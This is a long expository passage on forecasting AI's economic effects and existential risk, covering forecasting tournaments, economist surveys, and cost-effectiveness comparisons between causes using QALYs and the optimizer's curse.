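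Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11 percent in the more exposed two-fifths of occupations and rose by about 10 percent in the rest. Young people's employment in exposed jobs is therefore about 19 percent below where it would be if it had kept pace with the other occupations (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81). Older workers show no comparable gap. Firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more, and the declines are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to replace tasks.

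Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when they account for the education each occupation requires, it is smaller in national surveys, and the two groups of occupations had sometimes diverged before ChatGPT. But it kept widening long after interest rates peaked, which counts against the popular explanation that interest rates caused it. AI seems likely to have caused at least part of the gap.

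The 19 percent is a gap between groups, not a measure of jobs lost. A graduate who becomes a nurse instead of a programmer lowers employment in one group and raises it in the other, which widens the gap without adding to unemployment. Total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds at these firms fell by only about 2 percent.

Managers describe a similar pattern. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues surveyed American executives for *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (2026) and found little sign that overall employment would fall soon, but a shift from routine clerical jobs towards skilled technical ones. Large companies expected to cut jobs, while small ones expected to add a modest number. Under30CEO's *AI Adoption Is Driving Output, Not Layoffs, Anthropic Study Finds* reports on interviews at 58 of Anthropic's business customers. About two-thirds said AI had led them to hire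 fewer people than they otherwise would have, but only two had eliminated a role and dismissed someone as a result.

Anthropic uses AI far more heavily than most firms. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, estimate that by August 2026 its interactive AI agents worked six hours for every hour that employees worked. Output per person rose, including code written and sales closed, and junior positions made up a smaller share of technical hiring. The main limit on the agents' work became the time people had to check it. Even for non-technical staff, reading everything their agents wrote would take half the working week. Other firms may run into the same limit as they adopt more AI. Anthropic's hiring is a poor guide to theirs, though, because it is growing so fast that it can hire a smaller share of junior staff and still employ more of them every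 year.

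## Surveys and forecasting tournaments

Researchers cannot run experiments on human extinction or the economy of 2050, so to get numerical estimates they have to ask people what they expect.

### Collecting and scoring forecasts

A good forecasting question has an exact answer and a date. Average US economic growth from 2025 to 2029 can be looked up afterwards, whereas a prediction that AI will "transform the economy" is too vague to score. Forecasters usually answer numerical questions like the one about growth with percentiles. Someone whose 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles are 1, 2.5 and 4 percent thinks there is a 10 percent chance that growth will be below 1 percent and a 10 percent chance that it will be above 4 percent.

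For yes-or-no events, a common measure is the Brier score, (p − x)², where *p* is the stated probability and *x* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who believes the probability is *q* but reports *p* expects a score of

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

The last term is zero only when p = q, so forecasters do best by reporting what they believe. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property "proper".

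Researchers pool the answers because individual errors partly cancel out. If five people put a risk at 0.1, 0.5, 1, 5 and 30 percent, the median is 1 percent and the mean is 7.3 percent. The median limits the effect of one careless answer, but it would still be 1 percent if the highest estimate were 6 percent instead of 30. In a cost–benefit calculation, the expected loss is proportional to the probability, so using the mean instead of the median would make it about seven times larger.

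Scoring doesn't work for forecasts of extinction, because nobody would be left to compare them if it happened, and survival reveals very little about which forecaster was more accurate. Suppose one forecaster puts the risk of extinction by 2100 at 1 percent and another at 6 percent. Someone who finds them equally credible today and sees humanity survive until then should favour the first by only 51 to 49, because both thought survival very likely.

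### Substitutes for waiting

*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) proposes two ways around the problem. One is to score forecasters on early-warning indicators, which are short-run events closely related to the long-run danger. Ideally the indicators are only weakly correlated with each other, so that each adds information.

In reciprocal scoring, organisers randomly divide accurate forecasters into teams and reward each team for predicting another team's median answer, so feedback takes days instead of decades. If the other team is trying to answer accurately, the best way to predict its median is to do the same. But the teams could also settle on an obvious round number without doing any work, so organisers need rules that discourage collusion and lazy guessing. On short-run questions, people's scores for predicting each other closely track their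 scores for predicting events. It is unknown whether this holds for events decades away.

Reciprocal scoring also rewards conformity. A forecaster who has good private reasons to put a risk at 10 percent, but expects the other team to say 1 percent, scores best by answering 1 percent. Organisers can ask forecasters for both their own estimate and their prediction of the other team's, but must then avoid confusing the two. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs many of these studies, published *Introducing LEAP*, a report on a three-year panel of AI experts. The institute corrected the report after critics found that it had misdescribed the answers to a question about other people's views.

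### The Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament

The institute's largest test of these ideas took place in 2022, with 89 superforecasters and 80 specialists in subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams that eventually mixed the two groups. The organisers rewarded accuracy on short-run questions, good predictions of other people's forecasts and persuasive explanations. These were the median probabilities by 2100:

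| | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause (a tenth of humanity dies within five years) | 9% | 20% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.1% | 12% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |

Four months of discussion hardly changed either side's views. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues suggest in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (2025) that people look for evidence that confirms their views when they face little risk of an embarrassing result. They note that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and that these participants overestimated how worried others were.

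A more charitable explanation is that the groups disagree about how a technology that doesn't yet exist will behave, in which case four months of argument may have produced almost no evidence on the question. Even so, learning that equally capable people disagree should have brought the groups somewhat closer together.

The two groups were almost equally accurate on the 38 short-run questions resolved so far, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Both easily beat the public, but individuals in neither group beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. People with better short-run scores did not give consistently higher or lower estimates of long-run risk, so the scores can't show whether 1 or 6 percent is the better estimate.

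AI was an exception to the tie. The table gives the average probability each group assigned to what actually happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading comprehension) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

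Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters especially. This is some reason to trust the specialists more about the speed of AI progress, but all four results depend on how fast language models improved, so they amount to little more than one observation. They are also not direct evidence about whether capable AI is dangerous. Both groups overestimated progress on green hydrogen and on machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air.

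### What AI researchers expect

Surveys reach far more people than tournaments, but respondents spend less time on each answer. Katja Grace and co-authors surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. The median respondent gave an even chance that AI would outperform people at every task by 2047. When asked about automating every occupation, the median respondent gave 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so the second date should not be later than the first, but it is 69 years later.

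The 5 and 10 percent extinction risks that Jones used come from the same survey. Researchers who build AI systems know a lot about the technology, but that doesn't make them good at estimating small probabilities or predicting how the economy will respond to it.

### Forecasts of growth and work

Growth forecasts are easier to check, because governments publish growth figures. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and think tanks, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. The survey took eight hours on average. Experts earned $100 an hour and could win prizes for the best explanations, but not for accuracy.

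Respondents considered three scenarios for what AI will be able to do by the end of 2030, as cheaply and reliably as people do it today:

- With slow progress, AI can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day.
- With moderate progress, it can do almost all such jobs that take five days, and robots wash dishes as fast as people.
- With rapid progress, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It can shorten years of research to months or days, and robots can work in any home or factory.

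Respondents gave each scenario a probability, then forecast the economy both overall and under each scenario. The table gives average probabilities and median forecasts. Labour force participation is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one.

| | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of rapid progress by 2030 | 14% | 16% | 13% | 18% |
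| Yearly growth, 2025–2029 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.4% |
| The same, if progress is rapid | 3.3% | 3.7% | 3.7% | 3.5% |
| Yearly growth, 2045–2049 | 2.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| The same, if progress is rapid | 3.5% | 5.3% | 4.0% | 4.5% |
| Participation in 2050, if progress is rapid | 55% | 54% | 55% | 58% |

The economists' growth forecast of 2.5 percent is higher than most official and private forecasts, which are typically about 2 percent for the next few years and 1.7 percent in the long run. It is consistent with their median forecasts for 2025–2029 in the three scenarios, which were 2.0, 2.6 and 3.3 percent. Weighting these by the scenarios' average probabilities gives 2.47 percent.

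Labour force participation was 62.6 percent in 2025. Economists expect it to fall to 59.2 percent by 2050 even if AI progress is slow, mainly because the population is ageing. If progress is rapid, they expect it to fall to 55 percent, which means about 10 million fewer workers than in the slow scenario. They also expect the richest tenth of households to own 80 percent of wealth in the rapid scenario, up from 71 percent in 2023, although the median household's income would still rise.

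The forecasts behind these medians are very uncertain. Assuming rapid progress, the median economist's 80 percent range for growth in the late 2040s runs from 1 to 7 percent. Economists and AI experts make similar forecasts for the next few years but differ on the long run. Under rapid progress, a quarter of the AI experts expect growth of at least 10 percent in the late 2040s, while only a quarter of the economists expect more than 4.5 percent.

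The sample may not represent either profession well. The researchers invited 4,866 experts, and 147 of them (3 percent) completed the survey. Only two of the economists came from the list of well-known names, which included Nobel laureates. The researchers reweighted the economists' answers by experience and continent, but people willing to spend a day on AI forecasts may differ from their colleagues in other ways.

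The groups also want different policies. Most economists (72 percent) support retraining for displaced workers. Only 14 percent favour a government job guarantee, compared with 57 percent of the public, although economists expect a guarantee to raise participation more than any other policy in the survey.

### Is the disagreement about AI or its effects?

In 2025 the economist Tom Cunningham argued that people who disagree about AI's economic impact mostly disagree about how capable AI will become. Karger and colleagues tested this by splitting the variance of the economists' forecasts into four parts.

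| Source of variance | Growth, 2025–2029 | Growth, 2045–2049 | Participation, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each person's uncertainty about outcomes within a scenario | 79% | 75% | 57% |
| Disagreement between people about those outcomes | 16% | 19% | 40% |
| Each person's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 5% | 5% | 4% |
| Disagreement between people about the scenarios' probabilities | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

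Economists disagree far more about AI's effects than about its progress, and their individual uncertainty is larger than either disagreement. Their disagreement about progress makes little difference to expected growth because they expect even rapid progress to add little. A quarter of them put the probability of rapid progress at 7 percent or less, and another quarter at 20 percent or more, but moving 13 percentage points of probability from moderate to rapid progress raises expected growth in 2025–2029 by less than 0.1 percentage points.

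The method somewhat understates disagreement about progress because it merges the slow and moderate scenarios, and so counts a dispute over which of the two is more likely as a dispute about effects. A rough calculation from the survey's medians suggests that correcting this would shift only one or two points of the variance in near-term growth, too little to change the conclusion.

The long-run results are less reliable because the scenarios describe AI in 2030 and leave the following two decades open. If one economist imagined that AI would stop improving in 2030 and another imagined AI far beyond human ability by 2040, their forecasts for 2050 would differ because of their assumptions about AI progress, but the method would count the difference as a disagreement about economics. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that respondents may have interpreted the scenarios differently, though the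 written explanations suggest to them that this had a limited effect.

### Why economists expect so little extra growth

The reason economists gave most often was delay. Electricity, cars and personal computers all took decades to raise productivity. They also mentioned shortages of power and chips, ageing populations, lower immigration and trade wars. Some thought rapid progress could reduce output through unrest, war or loss of control over AI.

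*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, reports that respondents with the highest growth forecasts gave more weight to scientific breakthroughs. A few of them doubted that American GDP would still be a useful measure or that the United States would still exist.

Delay is a good reason to expect little extra growth before 2030, but a weaker one for the late 2040s, when, under rapid progress, AI would have surpassed people at most tasks at no greater cost at least 15 years earlier. Yet the economists' growth forecast for that scenario rises only from 3.3 to 3.5 percent. One reader of the summary objected that economists think of AI as speeding up existing work, when automated warehouses and factories could drop layouts and shifts designed for people.

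A better argument for cautious growth forecasts is that AI surpasses people at most tasks in the rapid scenario, but not all, and the remaining tasks could be bottlenecks that limit growth. The survey's design may still have made the answers too cautious. It displayed historical data prominently beside each question, and the researchers acknowledge that respondents may have stayed too close to it.

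### How recent AI forecasts have turned out

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics benchmark | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd, who expected more than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
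| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, in hours of human work | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Solving a major open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | Hundreds of important ones solved by October 2026 |

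Todd blames his early misses partly on not knowing whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last. He often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new one continued. He also overlooked how benchmark scores grow. A score that doubles from 2 to 4 percent may later double from 10 to 20 percent, rather than rise by 2 points to 12.

Todd's own revenue forecast of $225 billion for the end of 2026, by contrast, may prove too high. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* shows that median forecasts for several benchmarks were fairly close. Forecasters expected a score of 40 percent on FrontierMath by the end of 2025, and the result was 40.7 percent, but they underestimated the score on a cybersecurity benchmark by 20 points. People who follow AI closely can apparently predict its progress a year ahead reasonably well, and the larger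 errors come from longer forecasts.

AI systems are now good forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that the best were statistically level with superforecasters by July 2026. Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) reports that, in a separate contest, professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by a statistically insignificant 0.26 points per question, compared with 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. AI could forecast hundreds of early-warning indicators cheaply, but it gets no more feedback about extinction than people do.

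### Does a miss on AI mean a miss on GDP?

Forecasters who underestimated AI's abilities may also have underestimated its economic effects, but the economists' own answers imply only a small correction. If the chance of rapid progress doubled to 28 percent and the chance of slow progress fell by the same amount, the weighted average growth forecast for 2025–2029 would rise only from 2.47 to 2.65 percent. In February 2026 a separate panel of economists answered a shorter version of the survey. Their median probability of rapid progress was 20 percent, compared with 10 percent in the main study, but their median growth forecast for 2025–2029 was the same, 2.5 percent.

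The errors in the revenue forecasts are also still small compared with the economy. Revenue of $100 billion is about 0.3 percent of American GDP, and some of it comes from other countries. If growth averaged 3.3 percent over five years instead of 2.5 percent, yearly output at the end would be about 4 percent higher, or roughly $1.2 trillion. AI's customers may gain much more than they pay, but revenue alone doesn't measure that gain.

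Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. This only weakly supports their forecasts for 2050, because even models of explosive growth can begin with years of ordinary growth. The economists' forecasts of how highly capable AI would affect the economy remain untested.

The errors may also be related, because forecasters who were slow to accept a new trend in AI could make the same mistake about the economy. Relying on past trends works well for GDP, which has grown steadily for generations, but it would fail if AI changed the trend.

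AI use at work may give an earlier warning than GDP. Most forecasters in Todd's comparison expected AI to assist with 4 percent of work by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was 5.7 percent. On a similar measure, the economists in the main survey expected the share of work hours to rise from 3.4 percent in 2024 to 10 percent in 2030. At the recent pace, it would reach 10 percent by about 2028, though this would raise GDP only if people got more done in those hours.

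## Cost-effectiveness comparisons between causes

Economists compare causes by estimating how much good spending on each would do per dollar. A foundation with $10 million, for example, could buy malaria nets, campaign for better treatment of farmed hens or pay for research on dangerous pathogens. Forecasts of catastrophe and growth are not enough on their own to choose between these options.

### One scale for different benefits

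Health economists compare treatments for different illnesses by counting years of life. A quality-adjusted life-year (QALY) is one year in full health, and a year in poorer health counts as a fraction. The disability-adjusted life-year (DALY) measures losses instead. A death 40 years early counts as 40 DALYs, and ten years with a condition that reduces health by a fifth count as 2.

The same result can look very different on different scales. *Costs and cost-effectiveness of the Safer Births Bundle of Care intervention* estimates that a programme in Tanzania saved 580 babies and 382 mothers at $4,669 per life, or about $80 per year of life gained. If each year is valued at $2,983, the benefits are 36 times the cost. Babies and mothers count equally in cost per life, but saving a baby counts for more in cost per life-year because a baby gains about 65 years and a mother about 48.

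Putting a money value on benefits also allows comparisons with spending on trade or education. The Copenhagen Consensus, a project started by the Danish political scientist Bjørn Lomborg, was an early example. In 2004 eight leading economists ranked ways to spend an imaginary $50 billion, mainly by benefit–cost ratio. They put HIV prevention first and three climate proposals last. Critics replied that the result depended heavily on the discount rate and on which climate proposals the organisers had included.

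### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Effective altruism is a movement of people who try to do the most good with their money and careers. Its members often start by comparing whole problems, and split the benefit of an extra dollar into three factors:

The good done per extra dollar spent on a cause equals (good done per 1% of the problem solved) × (% of the problem solved per 1% more resources) × (% more resources per extra dollar).

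These are importance, tractability and neglectedness. The units in the middle cancel to leave good done per dollar, so the formula is true by definition. Here it is for two invented diseases:

| | Disease A | Disease B |
|---|---|---|
| Life-years lost each year | 50 million | 2 million |
| Yearly spending | $5 billion | $20 million |
| Share of the problem solved by 1% more spending | 0.2% | 0.05% |
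| Cost of that 1% | $50 million | $200,000 |
| Life-years saved | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| Cost per life-year | $500 | $200 |

Disease B causes one twenty-fifth as much harm as Disease A and responds less to money, but an extra dollar spent on it does 2.5 times as much good because it currently receives so little funding.

Tractability is often a guess, and a small budget may mean that earlier funders looked and found nothing worth funding. The research organisation Rethink Priorities (2026) also objects that donors fund projects rather than problems, and that projects within one cause differ greatly. It estimates that only 2 percent of the movement's work on priorities in 2025 compared projects across causes.

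### How much health programmes differ

Toby Ord compared 108 programmes from *Disease Control Priorities*, a reference work on health in developing countries. The best programme averted about 15,000 times as many DALYs per dollar as the worst, and 60 times as many as the median programme, which averted 5 DALYs per $1,000.

Some of that spread is error. The same reference work put the cost of deworming at about $3.40 per DALY. *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), by the charity evaluator GiveWell, quotes a supporter of one deworming charity who assumed that 26 percent of its money did nothing. That raised the cost to $4.60, which still looked excellent. Soon afterwards GiveWell found major problems in the reference work, as its *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry* recounts. The corrected deworming figure was roughly 100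 times higher, far more than the supporter had allowed for.

### Whether results carry over

A correct result in one setting may not hold in another. In *How Much Can We Generalize From Impact Evaluations?*, Vivalt (2020) examined 20 kinds of development programme, including bed nets, cash transfers and microfinance (small loans to poor people). According to Collins's *Generalisability*, the data covered 15,024 estimates from 635 papers. Someone who uses one study to predict the result of a similar one has a 61 percent chance of getting the direction of the effect right, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss. The predicted size is typically wrong by about 249 percent, which would be an error of about 5 percentage points if the average effect on school attendance were 2 percentage points.

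In slides on an earlier draft, Vivalt (2019) attributes only 9 percent of the variation in results to sampling error, so larger trials would hardly reduce it. Location also explains little of the variation. In an online discussion of the findings, Vivalt comments that a result from Kenya does not predict other results from Kenya very well. Programmes run by governments have smaller effects than those run by academics or charities, so a successful pilot may be less effective when expanded into a national programme.

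Some results do generalise. In the 2019 draft, predictions of an effect's direction were correct at least 90 percent of the time for the effect of bed nets on malaria and of conditional cash transfers on school enrolment, but barely more than half the time for microfinance.

The economist Rachel Glennerster thinks the problem is smaller than Vivalt does and doubts Vivalt's way of measuring it. Glennerster would ask why a programme worked and whether the same conditions hold in the new place. Vivalt worries that small details of how staff run a programme often matter more, but does not yet have convincing evidence of this. The 61 percent figure is for predictions based on one study alone, so an analyst who also knows the local conditions should do better. The figure also counts mistakes about effects close to zero, where getting the direction wrong does little harm.

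Selective publication can also exaggerate how well an intervention works. Collins cites research on "nudges", small changes in how people are offered a choice. In academic journals, nudges raised take-up by an average of 8.7 percentage points, but in 126 trials by two American nudge units the average was 1.4 points. Selective publication accounts for about 70 percent of the difference.

### Why the best-looking option disappoints

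Picking the option with the highest estimate creates a bias even when researchers publish everything. *Optimizer's curse* gives an example from James Smith and Robert Winkler, who named the problem in 2006. If three options are all worth zero and the random errors in their estimates have a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate averages 0.85. Gelman (2026), in *The optimizer's curse*, compares the problem to the winner's curse in auctions, where the contractor with the lowest bid has probably underestimated the cost. The chosen option may still be the best available, but its value will tend to be lower than estimated.

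The bias does more damage when some estimates are less reliable than others. *The best cause will disappoint you*, an essay by titotal, simulates 30 charities whose true effects have a standard deviation of 100 lives per $1 million. The errors have a standard deviation of 50 lives for half of the charities and 200 for the rest. The charity with the highest estimate comes from the less reliable group 93 percent of the time, but the charity with the highest estimate in the more reliable group saves nearly twice as many lives on average.

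The remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior, the value one would expect before seeing the estimate:

corrected value = w × estimate + (1 − w) × prior, where w = 1 / (1 + (spread of errors / spread of true values)²).

In the simulation, *w* is 0.8 for the reliable charities and 0.2 for the others. The prior is zero, so an estimate of 250 lives becomes 200 for a reliable charity and 50 for any other.

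Cost-effectiveness tends to vary by multiples, so the formula usually works better when applied to logarithms. For example, a typical programme might be worth 1, with true values varying by a factor of 10 (one standard deviation), and a new estimate of 1,000 might have an error of a factor of 100.

1. In powers of ten, the spread of true values is 1, the spread of errors is 2 and the estimate is 3.
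2. The weight on the estimate is 1/(1 + 2²) = 0.2.
3. The corrected value is 10^(0.2 × 3) = 10^0.6, or about 4.

The option that looked a thousand times better than a typical programme is therefore about four times better at the median. The mean is higher, at about 33, because there is a small chance of a very high value. The table compares this option with a well-tested programme whose estimate is 10 and whose error is a factor of 2.

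| | Median, true values vary 10-fold | Mean, 10-fold | Median, true values vary 3-fold | Mean, 3-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-tested programme | 8.3 | 10 | 5.2 | 6.2 |
| Speculative option | 4.0 | 33 | 1.5 | 2.6 |

Someone who maximises expected value should use the mean, which favours the speculative option if true values vary 10-fold. But that mean depends on the far tail of an assumed distribution, and if true values vary 3-fold, the tested programme is better on both measures. The Global Priorities Institute suggests using the actual distribution of cost-effectiveness as the prior, and lists finding that distribution as an open research question. Vivalt points out that the variation between studies can serve as the prior for trials of similar programmes, but it is much less clear what a plan to prevent extinction should be compared with.

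### Biosecurity against health spending

Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, calculate the cost per life-year of preventing extinction from biological weapons as

C / (N × L × R).

The cost *C* is $250 billion, enough to bring the world's health systems up to minimum international standards for a century. *N* is the expected number of extinctions in that century, and *L* is the number of life-years lost in each, about 10^16 (10 billion people for 1.6 million years). *R* is the share of the risk that the spending removes, which they set at 1 percent. They estimate *N* in three ways.

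| Basis of the risk estimate | Cost per life-year | Cost per life-year, discounted at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Survey at a 2008 conference | $0.13–$5 | $1,300–$52,000 |
| Research on dangerous pathogens | $31–$1,600 | $330,000–$16 million |
| Extrapolation from past wars and attacks | $18–$50 | $190,000–$500,000 |

Rich countries typically consider up to $100,000 per QALY a reasonable price. With discounting, only the survey-based estimate falls within that limit, and the survey was informal. The Australian Treasury lecture says the case for biosecurity remains substantial after steep discounting, but this is true of only one of the three estimates. The programme in Tanzania costs about $80 per life-year, which is less than any of the discounted estimates.

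The undiscounted figures need correcting for error. An error of a factor of 100 seems reasonable, since the estimates range from 13 cents to $1,600. Two models of the same type of project in another study, *Long-term cost-effectiveness of interventions for loss of electricity/industry*, gave averages that differed by a factor of about 300. For the prior, Ord's median implies a typical cost of $200 per life-year, and true values can again vary by a factor of 10.

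The middles of the three biosecurity ranges are about $0.80, $220 and $30. Correction moves them to $66, $204 and $137, which reduces the gap between the highest and lowest from 280-fold to threefold. The programme in Tanzania, with an error of a factor of 2, comes out at $86, so only the survey-based biosecurity estimate, at $66, is more cost-effective. With means instead of medians, all three biosecurity estimates are more cost-effective than the programme.

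A supporter of biosecurity could object that a prior based on ordinary health programmes rules out very large benefits to future generations almost by assumption. If true values varied by a factor of 1,000, the survey-based figure would be about $4. However, the estimate of 10^16 life-years assumes that humanity survives almost every other danger. With a hazard rate of 0.1 percent a year, the expected loss is 10^13 life-years, and every undiscounted cost in the table rises a thousandfold.

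### Health, animals and extinction in one model

Rethink Priorities (2023) built a model to compare health, animal welfare and existential risk, but called it inadequate for definitive comparisons. The organisation now uses a newer model to divide donations among eight or so charitable funds:

1. Researchers estimate each fund's effects in its own units, such as years of human life, years of chicken suffering avoided, or expected years of life saved by preventing catastrophes.
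2. Moral weights convert these into human life-years. With a weight of 0.01, for example, preventing 500 years of chicken suffering counts as 5 human life-years.
3. Further weights apply to six time periods, the last of which starts 500 years from now, and to different attitudes towards risk.
4. The model scores the funds under 14 worldviews, each with its own weights, and combines the results into one allocation.

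Rethink Priorities confirmed that the scores can be very sensitive to the weight placed on the last time period. Any weight meaningfully above zero gives the catastrophe funds very high scores. The money still goes to several causes because some of the 14 worldviews give the far future no weight. The split therefore depends heavily on which worldviews the researchers included and how much they believe each one, and these are judgments they can't test with a trial.

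The weights for animals raise the same difficulty. One reader pointed out that the lowest option above zero in the fund's public quiz values a shrimp's welfare at 0.1 percent of a human's, whereas comparing neuron counts would give about a millionth. Users can enter other values in an advanced mode. Rethink Priorities argues that donors who avoid these models still rely on such weights without stating them. This is a good reason to build the models, but it doesn't justify trusting the particular split between causes that they produce.

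### Should guesses compete with trial results?

GiveWell's 2011 post argues that donors reward secrecy when they rank charities by estimated value alone, ignoring how reliable the estimates are. Under that rule, the post argues, a charity would do best to announce a huge expected benefit and publish nothing that might lower the estimate.

The post also gives a mathematical reason to ignore extravagant claims. If the prior has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, and an estimate *X* has an error as large as *X*, the corrected value is X/(X² + 1). A claim of 10 is corrected to about 0.1, and a claim of 1,000 to about 0.001. But this result assumes that errors grow with the claim and that the prior is a normal distribution, whose thin tails make enormous values practically impossible. In the logarithmic example above, a larger estimate always raises the corrected value, so the formula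 alone is not a reason to dismiss work on extinction.

*The Optimizer's Curse and Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019), by a former GiveWell analyst, argues that the way effective altruists use rough estimates to rank causes has serious and neglected problems. A reader of titotal's essay replied that causes differ so much in their expected impact that the optimizer's curse matters less than other mistakes. Both could accept the correction formula, since *w* is close to 1 when true values vary widely enough. They disagree about how much true values vary, and nobody has measured this across causes because there is little evidence for work such as AI safety besides the disputed estimates.

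GiveWell lowers doubtful inputs individually. For example, it multiplies its main estimate for deworming by 0.13 because the evidence comes largely from a single experiment. In *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models*, GiveWell considers this approach mostly sufficient, with some room for improvement. titotal is not fully convinced, because adjusting each programme separately may overlook the bias from choosing among them.

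Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell, has proposed looking at a decision from several perspectives and limiting the influence of any very uncertain one. He notes that successful forecasters combine models in this way. A commenter on titotal's essay objected that this evidence is about predictions rather than decisions. If a donor combines several models and then maximises expected value, the model with the most extreme estimate can still determine the result.

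Funding only what trials have tested would be too strict. Smallpox eradication cost less than $300 million and probably saved millions of lives, but no trial could have tested it beforehand. It makes more sense to spend money first on reducing the errors in estimates for speculative projects, and then to let those projects compete once their estimates have been corrected. Millett and Snyder-Beattie likewise recommend more research on biological risks before anyone commits large sums based on unreliable estimates.

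### Timing, other donors and large budgets

The Global Priorities Institute's 2024 agenda also includes the question of when donors should give. If a fund earns 5 percent a year while the cost of saving a life rises by 3 percent a year, it can save 2.6 times as many lives in 50 years as it could today. But a 2 percent yearly chance that the fund fails or abandons its purpose eliminates the expected gain. Waiting is also risky for donors who want to prevent a particular danger, because the danger may arrive before they give.

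The agenda cites a 2021 paper by Philip Trammell about funders who differ in patience. In the simplest versions of its model, impatient funders pay for everything early, while patient ones save their money to spend later. If the patient funders gave early, their money would partly replace what the impatient funders would have spent anyway.

When donors share a goal, one donor's gift can displace money from others. Let *d* be the share of a gift that displaces other donors' money, *A* the benefit per dollar of the chosen charity and *B* the benefit per dollar of what those donors fund instead. Each dollar given then does (1 − d)·A + d·B of good. If *A* is 10, *B* is 2 and half of the gift displaces other money, the result is 6. A gift can also attract other donors, so *d* may be negative.

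Donors with different values can fail to cooperate. Suppose two donors each value a dollar spent on their own favourite cause at 10, on the other's favourite at 0 and on a third cause at 8. If each gives a dollar to their own favourite, each gets 10. If they agree to fund the third cause instead, each gets 16, but either could get 18 by funding their own favourite while the other keeps the agreement.

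A small donor who wants to do the most good can give everything to the charity with the highest expected benefit, but a large funder will run into diminishing returns. Suppose one programme's benefit per dollar starts at 10, another's starts at 6, and each falls by 1 for every $10 million spent on that programme. The first $40 million should all go to the first programme. A funder with $100 million should give $70 million to the first programme and $30 million to the second, at which point an extra dollar does equal good in either.

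Large funders may also spread their money to learn which new programmes work. Alexander Berger of Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) commented on titotal's essay that the optimizer's curse is one of many reasons he favours dividing money among different worldviews.

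## What economists' training prepares them for

Effective altruist organisations have long recommended a doctorate in economics to people who want to work on global priorities. The training prepares them very well for some of this work, but not all of it. The rewards of an academic career can also draw economists towards other questions.

### What a doctorate teaches

Economics doctoral students usually take courses in economic theory and statistics, then spend several years on their own research. They learn at least four skills that are useful here.

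| Skill | What it involves | A use in this field |
|---|---|---|
| Formal modelling | Working out what follows from precise assumptions | Finding when automated research would make growth explosive |
| Causal inference | Separating the effect of one change from everything else that happened | Testing whether AI speeds up programmers |
| Structural estimation | Fitting a theoretical model to data, then asking what would happen under other conditions | Estimating how easily researchers can replace computing power |
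| Welfare analysis | Comparing gains and losses to different people | Valuing a small cut in everyone's risk of death |

Economists get much less training in forecasting than in measuring past effects. An economist may be good at measuring how AI changed the work of one group of programmers but have no special skill at predicting when AI will do all of it.

Economics students also learn little moral philosophy. They learn to infer a discount rate from market returns or the value of a life from wages, but they rarely learn to defend a view on whether someone who never exists has lost anything.

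Many students now learn machine learning as a statistical tool, which is different from knowing how a laboratory trains a large model. This gap can matter a lot. For example, Whitfill and Wu's answer to whether a shortage of chips would hold back automated research depends on how large a useful experiment has to be, which is a question about machine learning.

Most economists also do not learn to collect qualitative evidence, such as interviews and case studies. There may be little other evidence on questions like how AI companies decide whether a model is safe to release.

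### The preference for "hard" methods

In *The Short-Termism of 'Hard' Economics*, Noy and Noy (2022) try to explain why academic economists have contributed so little to research on the very long-term future. They blame what the economist George Akerlof calls hardness bias, a preference for mathematics over words, numbers over interviews, and causal estimates over descriptions. They credit these standards with making economists less likely than other social scientists to mistake correlation for causation, but argue that economists apply them so strictly that they neglect important questions hard methods can't answer.

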